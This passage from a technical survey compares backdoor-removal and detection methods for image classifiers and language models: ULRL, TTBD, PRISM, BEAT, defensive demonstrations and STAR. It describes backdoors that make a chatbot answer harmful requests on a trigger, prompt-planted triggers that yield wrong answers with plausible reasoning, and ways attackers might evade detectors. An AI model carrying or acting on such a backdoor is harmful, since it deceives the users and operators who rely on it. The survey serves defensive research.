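On the same network, models repaired by ULRL had an ASR of 0.00% for every attack on Tiny ImageNet. A clean model's ASR is usually above zero, so the repaired models may hardly ever predict the target class. Completely losing one of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes would lower overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so a defender should check the accuracy of each class that ULRL resets.

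ULRL isn't suited to one image per class. With 50 or 100 images on CIFAR-10, it left too much of the LF, WaNet, SSBA and Input-Aware backdoors. It improved clearly at 250 images and worked best with 500 to 1,000. Fifty CIFAR-10 images is five per class. ULRL also had five per class when it used 1% of Tiny ImageNet, but that was 1,000 images, so the total may matter more for this method than the number per class.

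ULRL doesn't search for a trigger, so it can also address backdoors that don't rely on an added pattern. Min and colleagues trained a model to classify green cars as frogs. ULRL cut the ASR from 100% to zero, while ANP and fine-pruning left it at 60%. All the results for this attack are multiples of 20%, so the test set may have contained only five images.

### Reconstructing the trigger's effect on internal features

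Latent-change reconstruction, the method that *Robust Backdoor Removal* introduced in November 2025, looks for the effect of a trigger instead of the trigger itself. Just before its final layer, a network represents image i as a list of features, x̂ᵢ. Each class j has a list of weights, wⱼ, and apart from a constant for each class, the network chooses the class with the highest wⱼ · x̂ᵢ. For each class k, the method finds the smallest shift s that would give every clean image that label:

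minimize ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Suppose there are two features and two classes, with wₖ = (0, 1) and wⱼ = (1, 0). Images with features (3, 1) and (4, 1) score 2 and 3 lower for class k than for class j. The smallest single shift that is enough to close both gaps is (−1.5, 1.5), which has a length of 2.12.

For each rival class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so CIFAR-10 needs nine constraints per target class, however many images the defender has. The resulting optimization problem has one exact solution, while a search for trigger pixels can stop at a local optimum. But a single unusual image can determine a constraint.

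A backdoor should make the shift toward the target label unusually short. The method flags a class if its shift is more than 2 standard deviations shorter than the mean on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, or 3.5 on Tiny ImageNet. In the main tests, this identified the target label in all 18 backdoored models. Tiny ImageNet needed the stricter threshold because the shift for one class of its clean model was 2.45 standard deviations below the mean. A defender with a different dataset would have to choose a new threshold.

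The method then fine-tunes the model to classify each clean image correctly both with and without the shift. The next table compares it with CLP and ANP on the same backdoored ResNet-18 models. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then ASR, both averaged over six attacks. ANP and latent-change reconstruction used 5% of the training data.

| Dataset | Before | CLP | ANP | Latent-change reconstruction |
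|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.73% / 99.71% | 75.73% / 29.33% | 89.88% / 49.34% | 92.24% / 2.43% |
| GTSRB | 94.23% / 98.95% | 80.75% / 51.96% | 84.20% / 59.39% | 93.94% / 2.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.16% / 99.82% | 52.56% / 1.84% | 36.88% / 80.92% | 58.88% / 0.41% |

CLP was run with a u of 3 on all three datasets, but Zheng and colleagues used 5 on Tiny ImageNet, so CLP's accuracy there may be lower than necessary. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that favors weights whose loss changes little under small disturbances. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly better than latent-change reconstruction on both accuracy (92.86%) and ASR (2.02%), but on GTSRB it left an ASR of 34.09%.

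With 1% of the training data, latent-change reconstruction still worked on CIFAR-10 (90.64% accuracy, 0.96% ASR). On GTSRB, accuracy fell to 70.17%. The paper attributes this drop to the dataset's complexity, but the method also gave the shifted images four times as much weight on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10.

### Comparison with Shapley ranking

None of the four papers tests its method against Shapley Pruning. All four include ANP, but its results vary too much to be used to compare methods across papers. Its average ASR on CIFAR-10 is 14% in Min and colleagues' tests, 18% in Zheng and colleagues' and 49% in the latent-change paper. ANP took 22 seconds to run in Zheng and colleagues' test and 614 in Min and colleagues', so the times below are only rough guides.

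| Method | What replaces the missing data | Do interactions between neurons count? | Trigger inversion | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Pruning | Inverted trigger | Yes, through many removal orders | Once per class | About 21 minutes on GTSRB |
| AWM | Harmful change to the image | Indirectly, by fitting all masks together | One search per round, for any wrong label | Not reported |
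| CLP | Bound from the weights | No | None | 3 seconds on CIFAR-10 |
| ULRL | Response to unlearning | Indirectly, by changing all weights together | None | 80 seconds on CIFAR-10 |
| Latent-change reconstruction | Smallest shift in features | Only their combined effect | In features, once per class | Not reported |

Ignoring interactions between channels can sometimes help CLP find a backdoor. If either of two channels can carry the backdoor alone, CLP could give both a high score, while the shortcuts that Guan and colleagues use in Shapley estimation might miss both. However, Shapley values for accuracy can show whether ordinary recognition also depends on a channel, which CLP's scores can't show.

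The amount of clean data gives a simple rule for choosing:

- **None:** try CLP first, because it takes seconds, and check the pruned model on unlabeled pictures. If the result is poor and the network has batch normalization, try the version of Shapley Pruning that reconstructs images.
- **About one image per class:** use Shapley Pruning if inversion finds a clear, small trigger. Otherwise use AWM, and expect a larger loss of accuracy.
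- **At least 250 images in total:** try ULRL, and compare it with ANP, especially on a VGG network.
- **About 5% of the training set:** try latent-change reconstruction and FT-SAM, and keep the model with the better accuracy if both appear to have removed the backdoor.

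## Repairing a model from the inputs it receives

Once an attack has started, some of the inputs that reach the model contain the attacker's real trigger. Shapley Pruning has to search for a substitute trigger, and most other repairs rely on indirect signs such as unusual weights. A defender who saves incoming inputs has better evidence, but the triggered inputs are unlabeled and mixed with ordinary ones.

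Test-Time Backdoor Defense (TTBD), which Guan and colleagues published in 2024, repairs a model with one batch of such inputs. In most of their tests, the batch has 100 images, and ten carry the trigger. The defender needs the model's weights but no clean data. TTBD picks out a few inputs that probably carry the trigger, uses them to estimate which neurons are responsible for the backdoor, and prunes those neurons.

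A defender who uses live inputs also doesn't need to find suitable clean data. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested leading repairs with clean data from different sources in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*. The repairs worked well with data that closely matched the training set and much worse with data from elsewhere. Live inputs match how the defender uses the model, but they may differ from its training data.

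### Finding triggered inputs by pruning

TTBD can use any detector to pick out the triggered inputs. Guan and colleagues tried TeCo, which looks for uneven responses to image corruptions, and a new method called Detection During Pruning (DDP). DDP prunes the neurons that one input activates most and measures how this affects the whole batch:

1. Run the batch through the network and record the label of every input.
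2. Estimate how important each neuron is to the whole batch, using Shapley values and treating the recorded labels as correct.
3. For one input x, find the neurons that are highly active on x but have low Shapley values.
4. Prune those neurons, run the whole batch again and count the labels that change.
5. Restore the neurons and repeat for every other input.
6. Flag the six inputs that caused the most changes.

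The count in step 4, divided by the size of the batch, is the prediction change score:

PCS(x) = (1/n) · Σ 1[fₓ(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of inputs in the batch, f(xᵢ) is the original network's label for input i, and fₓ(xᵢ) is its label after pruning for x. The bracketed term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose ten of 100 inputs carry a trigger, and pruning for a clean input usually changes three to eight labels, giving it a score of 0.03 to 0.08. Pruning for a triggered input also disables the backdoor, so the ten triggered inputs lose the target label and the score rises to between 0.13 and 0.18.

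In this example, the gap between triggered and clean inputs equals the triggered share of the batch, 0.10. If only one input in 100 carried the trigger, the gap would be 0.01, less than the ordinary variation among clean inputs. DDP therefore depends on a fair number of triggered inputs in the batch.

Guan and colleagues stop pruning for an input once accuracy falls below a threshold, so that general damage to the network doesn't inflate the score. They don't explain how to measure accuracy at this step without labels. If they mean agreement with the recorded labels on the same batch, accuracy is 1 − PCS, and the threshold also limits the score. With a threshold of 90%, for example, pruning would stop as soon as the score passed 0.10.

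DDP also relies partly on activation, which is an unreliable guide to backdoor neurons. The weight rescaling that could hide a backdoor channel from CLP might also hide it from DDP, because it makes the channel less active without changing the network's outputs. The paper doesn't test DDP against an attacker who knows about it.

### Pruning without labels or clean data

TTBD treats the flagged inputs as triggered and takes the original model's labels for them as the target labels. At this stage, the ASR is the share of flagged inputs that keep those labels as TTBD removes neurons. With six inputs, this ASR changes in steps of about 17 percentage points. Guan and colleagues estimate Shapley values from 40 removal orders and stop each order early, as in Shapley Pruning.

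TTBD also ranks the neurons by their contribution to accuracy, using the whole batch and the absolute Shapley value. It then applies the two-list rule, pruning neurons that rank high for ASR and low for accuracy. The paper doesn't give the cutoffs for "high" and "low", so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose them.

TTBD doesn't fine-tune the pruned network. If ten of 100 inputs carry a trigger and the detector flags six inputs, at least four triggered inputs remain among the other 94. Their recorded label is the one the attacker chose, so fine-tuning on the 94 could preserve the backdoor.

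The same wrong labels affect the accuracy ranking. Removing a backdoor neuron can change the labels of triggered inputs, and this ranking counts those changes as errors even though the new labels may be right. The effect is small when ten of 100 inputs carry a trigger. If half of them did, backdoor neurons would look essential to accuracy, and the two-list rule would probably keep them. Guan and colleagues tested sets with up to 20% triggered inputs, so their results don't show what share would cause a problem. A defender could reduce the effect by leaving flagged inputs out of the accuracy ranking.

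### Results on five combinations of dataset and network

Guan and colleagues compared TTBD with fine-pruning and ANP, which each received 5% of the clean training data, and with DBD, which had the whole poisoned training set. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that they chose these methods because no earlier test-time defense repaired the model.

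Each cell lists average clean accuracy, then average ASR. The appendix by Guan and colleagues is the source for DenseNet161 and CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and network | Attacks | Before | TTBD with DDP | TTBD with TeCo | ANP | Fine-pruning | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 7 | 92.31% / 88.18% | 89.67% / 2.32% | 89.35% / 1.55% | 87.82% / 12.65% | 92.51% / 66.09% | 75.93% / 15.49% |
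| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 7 | 89.88% / 85.40% | 87.57% / 2.64% | 87.45% / 65.59% | – | 89.91% / 83.11% | 56.71% / 8.49% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet161 | 5 | 83.65% / 88.28% | 80.00% / 3.53% | 77.06% / 30.98% | 77.51% / 2.33% | 84.84% / 69.21% | 58.87% / 64.16% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet18 | 5 | 67.83% / 91.51% | 65.18% / 1.88% | 64.63% / 13.86% | 63.74% / 26.99% | 66.40% / 60.47% | 56.91% / 95.13% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 6 | 54.31% / 99.01% | 50.12% / 2.11% | 50.96% / 2.12% | 50.33% / 46.11% | 50.90% / 87.04% | 44.38% / 99.18% |

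DDP kept the average ASR below 4% in every setting. Its advantage over ANP on the CIFAR-10 ResNet comes mostly from Blended, SIG and LF, for which ANP left an ASR between 18% and 37%, compared with less than 5% for each of the other four attacks. Shapley Pruning failed on the same three attacks in the re-test described earlier. All three add a faint pattern to the whole image, so real triggered inputs seem most useful when substitutes for the trigger are poor.

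TTBD needs a detector that works on the defender's network. On the VGG models, TeCo's AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing, and TTBD with TeCo left an ASR above 80% for five of the seven attacks. Accuracy still fell by 2.4 points, so a defender could lose accuracy without removing the backdoor. WaNet was an exception, with an ASR of 1.38%, perhaps because TeCo did detect its triggers.

On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy with DDP fell by 4.2 points on average and by 10.1 for the Input-Aware attack. Guan and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the lack of fine-tuning and to these networks having fewer redundant neurons. But fine-pruning and ANP had clean data and still lost 3.4 and 4.0 points. TTBD may also lose accuracy because its batch is too small to represent all 200 classes. Ninety clean images drawn at random would cover about 73 classes, so neurons that matter only to the others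 could look unimportant.

### How fair the comparison is

TTBD uses far fewer images than ANP, but some of them contain the real trigger, which ANP doesn't use. A defender can also run ANP before deploying the model but must wait for an attack to run TTBD. The results therefore show what a defender can gain from triggered inputs, but they don't show that TTBD should replace ANP.

The benchmark's settings may also affect the comparison. Guan and colleagues followed the default settings of BackdoorBench. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that BackdoorBench's version of ANP chooses the pruning threshold using the attack success rate on test data, which a real defender can't measure. When they used a rule that didn't depend on the attack success rate, ANP lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 6.4 points instead of 2.5. If Guan and colleagues' version of the benchmark worked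 the same way, their ANP results relied on information that a real defender would lack.

Xu and colleagues also found that BackdoorBench doesn't finish training its WaNet and Input-Aware models properly on CIFAR-10. The learning rate should fall late in training but never does, which leaves clean accuracy lower than it could be. Any repair that includes fine-tuning can therefore raise accuracy by completing the training. When they trained models the same way as the WaNet ones but with almost no poisoned data, fine-pruning raised accuracy by 1.7 points. This may explain why fine-pruning didn't seem to lower accuracy for WaNet and Input-Aware in Guan and colleagues' tests. TTBD only prunes, so it can't gain accuracy by completing the training.

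Newer methods have also made some of these comparisons out of date. *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, by Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), defends a model during training, as DBD does, but reports a minimal ASR with a negligible loss of accuracy. It deliberately trains a separate model to learn the backdoor, then uses that model to find poisoned training examples. For finished models, *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) needs less than 0.1% clean data, which would be fewer than 50 images on CIFAR-10. It widens the gap between the model's score for the backdoor class and its scores for other classes on clean images. A defender with even a small trusted set may therefore not have to wait for an attack before repairing the model.

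Guan and colleagues don't report robust accuracy or how many of DDP's six flagged inputs really carried a trigger.

### What the detector and the Shapley ranking contribute

Guan and colleagues also tried replacing each stage with a simpler one. In one test, they chose inputs at random instead of using DDP. The other test, the comparison with activation ranking described earlier, kept DDP. The table lists clean accuracy, then ASR, on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

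| Attack | Random inputs, Shapley ranking | DDP, activation ranking | DDP, Shapley ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.30% / 10.90% | 88.58% / 51.53% | 88.50% / 2.51% |
| Blended | 85.29% / 92.90% | 88.65% / 3.28% | 88.53% / 2.24% |
| SIG | 82.92% / 81.08% | 83.30% / 18.10% | 89.59% / 2.77% |
| LF | 85.56% / 91.88% | 85.32% / 35.74% | 90.47% / 2.72% |
| WaNet | 83.21% / 78.78% | 91.02% / 0.50% | 91.07% / 0.78% |
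| Input-Aware | 82.09% / 92.63% | 89.95% / 1.47% | 88.47% / 1.97% |
| SSBA | 84.71% / 8.42% | 90.35% / 3.97% | 91.09% / 3.28% |
| Average | 83.73% / 65.23% | 88.17% / 16.37% | 89.67% / 2.32% |

TTBD depends most on its detector. When inputs were chosen at random instead, the average attack success rate stayed at 65.23%, and accuracy fell by 8.58 points. TTBD looks for neurons that keep the chosen inputs at their original labels, so when those inputs are clean, it finds neurons that the network needs to recognize ordinary objects.

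Random selection still removed most of the BadNets and SSBA backdoors, possibly by luck. If Guan and colleagues drew six inputs from a batch with ten triggered ones, the chance of drawing at least one triggered input was 48%. A single triggered input might sometimes be enough to find the right neurons, which would explain why ASR either fell to around 10% or stayed near or above 80%.

The benefit of the Shapley ranking is less certain because it depends heavily on the BadNets result. Activation ranking left an ASR of 51.53% on BadNets, nearly identical to the 51.52% left by fine-pruning, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Without BadNets, the average ASR is still clearly lower with Shapley values (2.3%) than with activation ranking (10.5%). The Shapley ranking also kept accuracy five to six points higher for SIG and LF.

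### How many triggered inputs the repair needs

On the CIFAR-10 VGG19 models, Guan and colleagues varied the triggered share and the size of the batch separately, using DDP.

| Batch size | Triggered share | Triggered inputs | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 87.00% | 2.79% |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 86.88% | 2.62% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 87.57% | 2.64% |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 87.68% | 1.74% |
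| 200 | 10% | 20 | 87.94% | 2.06% |

Five triggered inputs were enough to remove all seven backdoors. If DDP still flagged six inputs in these tests, at least one of them was clean, so the repair tolerates some mistakes. Guan and colleagues say that performance rises with the share of triggered inputs and the batch size, but the differences are small, and individual attacks don't follow the trend consistently. For Input-Aware, the attack success rate was 1.28% when 5% of inputs were triggered, 3.92% at 10% and 1.67% at 20%.

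The loss of accuracy was also larger for Blended than on average. With five triggered inputs in a batch of 100, accuracy fell from 90.81% to 82.34%, but with ten it fell only to 86.97%. A defender who has time to wait might therefore collect more than five triggered inputs.

An attacker may also send triggered inputs so rarely that most batches contain one or none. Guan and colleagues designed a variant for this case, TTBD-SPARSE, and tested it with 1% of inputs triggered. It combines 20 batches into a set of 2,000 inputs, about 20 of them triggered, and uses both TeCo and DDP to find the triggered ones.

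| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.23% | 83.05% | 90.22% | 9.67% |
| Blended | 93.76% | 84.88% | 94.88% | 8.98% |
| SIG | 91.45% | 88.27% | 91.47% | 1.50% |
| LF | 93.76% | 83.69% | 86.74% | 7.60% |
| WaNet | 91.48% | 87.33% | 89.91% | 0.89% |
| Input-Aware | 91.09% | 82.69% | 90.61% | 6.97% |
| SSBA | 93.43% | 81.62% | 73.44% | 4.28% |
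| Average | 92.31% | 84.50% | 88.18% | 5.70% |

The repair still removed most of each backdoor, but accuracy fell by 7.8 points, almost as much as with randomly chosen inputs. The flagged inputs probably included more clean ones. Collecting 2,000 inputs provides more triggered examples but doesn't increase their share, so DDP's scores for triggered and clean inputs remain close together.

This may be why the sparse version adds TeCo, but TeCo doesn't work on every network. The starting accuracies in the sparse test match those of the ResNet, where TeCo worked well. On VGG19, where TeCo did no better than guessing, the combination would probably do worse. The paper doesn't explain how it combines the two detectors' scores or how many inputs the combination flags.

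The larger collection also takes more computation. DDP creates a different pruned network for each input and runs the whole batch through it, so a batch of 100 inputs requires at least 10,000 predictions. A single batch of 2,000 requires at least four million. Guan and colleagues report using a server with eight graphics cards but give no running times.

### When no input carries a trigger

TTBD always flags a fixed number of inputs, so if a batch contains no triggered inputs, the six with the highest scores are all clean. The method still prunes the neurons that keep those inputs' labels unchanged. Guan and colleagues didn't test this case, but their test with six randomly drawn inputs suggests what would happen, because only 0.6 of the six carried a trigger on average and the method was working mostly from clean images.

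By that comparison, a repair without triggered inputs might lower accuracy by around eight or nine points and leave any backdoor in place. This is an inference, and the real loss could differ for two reasons. First, DDP picks the inputs whose active neurons affect the batch most, and pruning for them could do more damage than pruning for random inputs. Second, the loss may depend on the stopping rule. With random inputs, the accuracy loss ranged only from 8.2 to 9.0 points across the seven attacks, which suggests that pruning stopped at a set limit. A stricter limit would reduce the damage.

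Batches without triggered inputs may be common. If 1% of traffic carries a trigger, about 37% of 100-input batches contain no triggered inputs, and at 0.1%, about 90% contain none. A defender who ran TTBD on every batch would therefore damage the model repeatedly, even during a real attack. The model may also have no backdoor, in which case every batch is clean. Xu and colleagues measured how much accuracy models without a working backdoor lost under 16 defenses, but TTBD wasn't one of them.

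A defender can check the flagged inputs before pruning:

- **Compare their labels.** In an attack with one target label, triggered inputs should nearly all have the same label. If the six flagged inputs have several different labels, most of them are probably clean, unless the attack has several targets. Matching labels are weaker evidence of an attack, because DDP might also flag clean images from one class.
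- **Look at the pictures.** A person can check six images in a minute. Even an invisible trigger gives itself away if the model has labeled a dog and a truck as airplanes.
- **Work on a copy.** If pruning the copy lowers agreement with the original labels across the whole batch before the flagged inputs change labels, the defender can discard it and wait for more evidence.

These checks aren't part of TTBD as Guan and colleagues describe it. They would need some human attention, but only when the defender is about to change the model.

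### What happens before and after the repair

If the model has to answer at once and the ASR is 88%, about nine of the ten triggered inputs in a batch succeed before the repair starts, or about 18 of the 20 in the sparse case. An online marketplace could hold uploads until it had a full batch, then repair the model and classify the pictures again, but a car couldn't wait until it had seen 100 traffic signs.

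The repair also depends on which triggers the attacker has used. If the attacker planted a second trigger that relies on different neurons and hasn't used it yet, the batch contains no evidence of it. The defender should therefore keep saving and screening inputs even after a repair appears to have worked.

Learning from live traffic also gives the attacker some influence over the defense. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that continues training on unlabeled data. On one set of office-object images, the average ASR was 81.6% with one training method and 57.6% with another. TTBD doesn't train the model, so this attack wouldn't work in the same way. But an attacker might send unusual clean inputs that score highly in DDP, causing TTBD to prune useful neurons, though nobody seems to have tested this.

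TTBD may also damage recognition of the target class. If "airplane" is the target label, the flagged inputs all count as airplanes, so neurons that help the network recognize real airplanes could rank high for ASR. The accuracy ranking should protect those neurons, but a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains only about nine real airplanes. The average drop in accuracy of 2.64 points on the CIFAR-10 ResNet could come from a drop of up to 26 points in one class.

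### Other defenses that learn from live inputs

Nobody outside the team that developed TTBD seems to have re-tested it. The closest later method is FIRE, from Ahlers and colleagues, which also learns from flagged inputs but doesn't change the weights. A defender with the clean images FIRE needs could run it while collecting inputs for TTBD. This would give some protection starting with the first flagged input and a permanent repair later, but nobody appears to have tested the combination.

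*InstantForget* (2026) also edits a model's internal features without changing its weights. It compares the features of paired clean and triggered inputs to estimate which directions the trigger affects, then suppresses those directions before the final layer. *InstantForget* warns that these directions can nearly match the one the final layer uses to recognize the target class. A test based on such a direction can therefore mistake clean images of the target class for triggered ones. Live traffic doesn't provide paired inputs, so a defender would first have to reconstruct the trigger or find another way to make the pairs.

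PRISM, which Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, introduced, uses live inputs to adapt a separate model that checks the suspect one. They argue that repairs based on a backdoored model's own neurons are fragile, because an attacker can train the model to hide the unusual activity those repairs look for. The checker is a vision-language model such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a written label. PRISM processes each input as follows:

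1. Get the suspect model's label, y.
2. Use the vision-language model to score every class. The score combines the image's similarity to the class name with its similarity to the average features of earlier images accepted as that class.
3. Compute Δ = exp(score of y − highest score of any other class).
4. Return y if Δ is above a threshold for that class. Otherwise, return the vision-language model's label.
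5. If the input passed, use it to update the average features and the threshold.

Suppose the suspect model labels a picture of a dog containing the trigger "airplane". If the vision-language model scores "airplane" at 2 and "dog" at 4, Δ is exp(2 − 4), or about 0.14. For a real airplane with those scores reversed, Δ is exp(4 − 2), or about 7.4. PRISM starts with a simpler threshold and shifts to the full version over about 100 inputs, the size of one TTBD batch. Unlike TTBD, it can correct answers during that time.

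On CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced ASR to below 1% and slightly improved clean accuracy. It needs no access to the suspect model's weights and doesn't depend on how many inputs carry a trigger. But it must check every input for as long as the model is in use, and the defender must trust the vision-language model and be able to describe the classes in words. Its results don't include a comparison with TTBD.

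Other methods could use the inputs that TTBD flags. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) considers a defender who has a few examples with the real trigger. The method fine-tunes the model on triggered data to estimate how the backdoor changes the weights, so the defender can target that change without erasing everything else. Flagged inputs might supply those examples, though any clean images among them would make the estimate less precise.

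A defender who has the original training data, and not just the finished model, can trace the attack back to that data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts with as little as one affected input, estimates which training examples caused the wrong answer, and retrains the model without them. It needs much less evidence from live traffic than TTBD does.

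## Language models and vision-language models

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the defenses described so far protect image classifiers, and several of them don't work when the output is text.

### What changes when the output is text

An attacker may backdoor a chatbot so that a trigger makes it answer dangerous requests it would normally refuse. The answers differ from request to request, so there is no single target label. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, point out that this defeats trigger inversion, which needs a target that many inputs share. Neural Cleanse can try every class of a classifier in turn, but a language model has too many possible outputs to try.

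The trigger is also harder to search for in text than in images, because an algorithm can adjust a pixel by a small amount but has to replace a whole word. The trigger may not even be a word. Attackers have used rare strings such as "cf", fixed sentences, Biblical style, unusual sentence structures and rewritten task instructions. Deleting odd words can remove "cf" but leaves a Biblical style in place.

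For a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, ASR is usually the share of triggered harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) detects refusals by searching for keywords, so a nonsensical answer can count as a successful attack.

Many users can access a language model only through a paid service that returns text, so they have to defend against backdoors by screening or changing their prompts.

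### Testing each prompt with a harmful probe

BEAT, the detector that Yi and colleagues introduced, needs only the model's text. It relies on the trigger's effect on refusals, which is similar for every request even though the harmful answers differ:

1. Choose a harmful request that the model consistently refuses, such as one for a program that breaks into a government database. This is the probe.
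2. Send the probe alone ten times and keep the first ten words of each answer.
3. Join each incoming prompt to the probe and collect ten more short answers.
4. Convert all the answers to vectors with a small language model, measure the distance between the two sets, and flag the prompt if the distance is above a threshold.

The distance is the earth mover's distance, the smallest total change needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose the model refuses the probe ten times out of ten, and the distance between a refusal and a compliant answer is 0.8. If joining a prompt to the probe makes seven of the ten answers compliant, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If an ordinary prompt makes one answer compliant, the score is 0.08.

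Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo with triggers of different lengths, and on five Llama 2 models that attackers had backdoored by corrupting the human feedback used in training. The average AUROC was 0.996, and BEAT caught every triggered prompt at a 5% false-alarm rate. When the trigger was a sentence structure, AUROC was 0.937 with one probe and 0.965 with three. These scores may be lower because joining the prompt to the probe disturbs such a trigger.

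*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) re-tested BEAT on five models with one to four billion parameters and found much worse results. The best AUROC was 0.744, and at a 5% false-alarm rate BEAT caught at most 2% of triggered prompts. On two models without safety training, AUROC was below 0.10, because clean prompts scored higher than triggered ones. BEAT needs a model that reliably refuses the probe, and these models may not have.

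The re-test differs from the original experiments, though. Its backdoor apparently responds to Shakespearean style, while the main tests by Yi and colleagues used added words. The re-test used only 50 triggered and 50 clean prompts per model, and the backdoor barely worked on one of the five models, with an ASR of 4% and 8% in two of the paper's other experiments. Even so, the re-test gives defenders a reason to check that the model refuses the probe before relying on BEAT.

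BEAT also can't be expected to find triggers that don't affect whether the model refuses. The same paper reports a test on EmbedX, an attack that changes the vectors representing certain words so that those words flip the model's classification of a text. AUROC ranged from 0.340 to 0.926 over six models, but BEAT never caught more than 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. Even for the model with the 0.926 AUROC, a few clean inputs must have scored above nearly all the triggered ones.

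### Adding worked examples to the prompt

A user who can't change the model can still defend against a backdoor by changing the prompt. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2025) put correctly answered examples before each query to demonstrate the task and counteract the trigger. The examples can be random or similar to the query. In a third version, another language model first writes a reason for each answer. The defender only has to check that the answers are right, because an example that contains the trigger is still useful if its label is correct.

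The main tests used Llama 2 7B models trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. The defender supplied five examples per class. The table lists ASR for sorting film reviews into positive and negative and for sorting questions into six types. Back-translation, an older defense, translates the query into Chinese and back to disrupt the trigger.

| Task | Trigger | No defense | Back-translation | Random examples | Examples with reasons |
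|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Rare word | 99.12% | 29.03% | 17.28% | 10.31% |
| Reviews | Fixed sentence | 99.01% | 50.00% | 60.00% | 52.85% |
| Reviews | Biblical style | 69.08% | 31.35% | 38.49% | 27.63% |
| Reviews | Sentence structure | 100% | 33.77% | 55.00% | 40.46% |
| Questions | Rare word | 99.19% | 48.27% | 39.51% | 12.02% |
| Questions | Fixed sentence | 100% | 76.17% | 2.04% | 0.20% |
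| Questions | Biblical style | 52.34% | 21.38% | 0.41% | 0.00% |
| Questions | Sentence structure | 100% | 7.74% | 5.70% | 0.20% |

The examples almost eliminated three of the four backdoors on questions but left substantial attack success rates on reviews, where back-translation did better against two triggers. Using five examples per class meant 30 examples for questions and ten for reviews, which may explain part of the difference. Examples that included reasons hardly changed accuracy on reviews but lowered it by 6.6 to 8.6 points on questions.

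These tests use the language model as a classifier, so they don't deal with open-ended output. In a general chatbot, the defender may not know which task a query belongs to, so can't pick suitable examples. Mo and colleagues also asked Llama 3 8B to check its own first answer, which needs no examples. On film reviews, this cut ASR from 100% to 30.70% for the fixed sentence and from 99.67% to 23.36% for the rare word. Longer prompts and second answers both add computation to every query.

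### Triggers planted only in the prompt

The backdoors discussed so far are in the weights, but an attacker who controls part of the prompt can get similar behavior from an untouched model. Suppose a company resells access to a language model and secretly adds worked arithmetic examples to each prompt. Whenever a question in these examples contains a certain phrase, the solution has an extra step that doubles the result. The model imitates the pattern, and a customer whose question contains the phrase gets a wrong answer with plausible reasoning. Repairing the weights can't remove this backdoor because it is in the prompt.

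Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, detect such attacks from the model's written reasoning. They observe that the extra step is very likely given the prompt but would be unlikely without it. For each token rₜ of the reasoning, STAR computes

sₜ = log P(rₜ | prompt, earlier reasoning) − log P(rₜ | earlier reasoning)

It then keeps a running total that rises only when large values persist:

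gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 2)

STAR skips the first ten tokens, where the estimates are unstable, and flags the input if g exceeds 8.5. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.001 without it. With natural logarithms, s is 6.8, so the total rises by 4.8, and two such tokens in a row are enough to flag the input. An ordinary token might have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, which give an s of 0.7 and lower the total.

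Park and colleagues ran three prompt-based attacks on two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of reasoning problems. On the two 8B models, the check's AUROC was at least 0.988 in all 30 tests. With Llama 3 8B on grade-school math problems, the check took 0.21 seconds, compared with 1.15 seconds for a detector that prompts the model to review its reasoning. The fixed threshold worked poorly on some tasks. With Qwen3 8B on the grade-school problems, F1 was only 0.61 for one attack, even though AUROC was 0.9997.

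The results for larger models are less certain. For one attack on the 70B model, the paper gives an F1 of 0.997 in the text but 0.888 in the results table. On a letter-manipulation task, AUROC for the 32B model fell to 0.75 for one attack and 0.85 for another.

An attacker can also try to corrupt the reasoning within the first ten tokens. Park and colleagues argue that this makes the attack fail, and in most of their tests the attack success rate fell sharply. But on one set of questions with the 32B model, it rose by 2.8 points, while STAR detected only 25% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate.

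STAR needs token probabilities, so it suits a company that hosts the model better than a customer who receives only text. Park and colleagues expect it to work against backdoors in the weights too, but they haven't tested this. It may work less well there, because a model that memorized a malicious answer in training might continue it with high probability even without the prompt, which would make s smaller.

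### Removing directions from a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into features, a small network called an adapter converts these into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. Developers often fine-tune only the adapter for a new task, so an attacker who supplies or performs that fine-tuning can plant a backdoor in the adapter.

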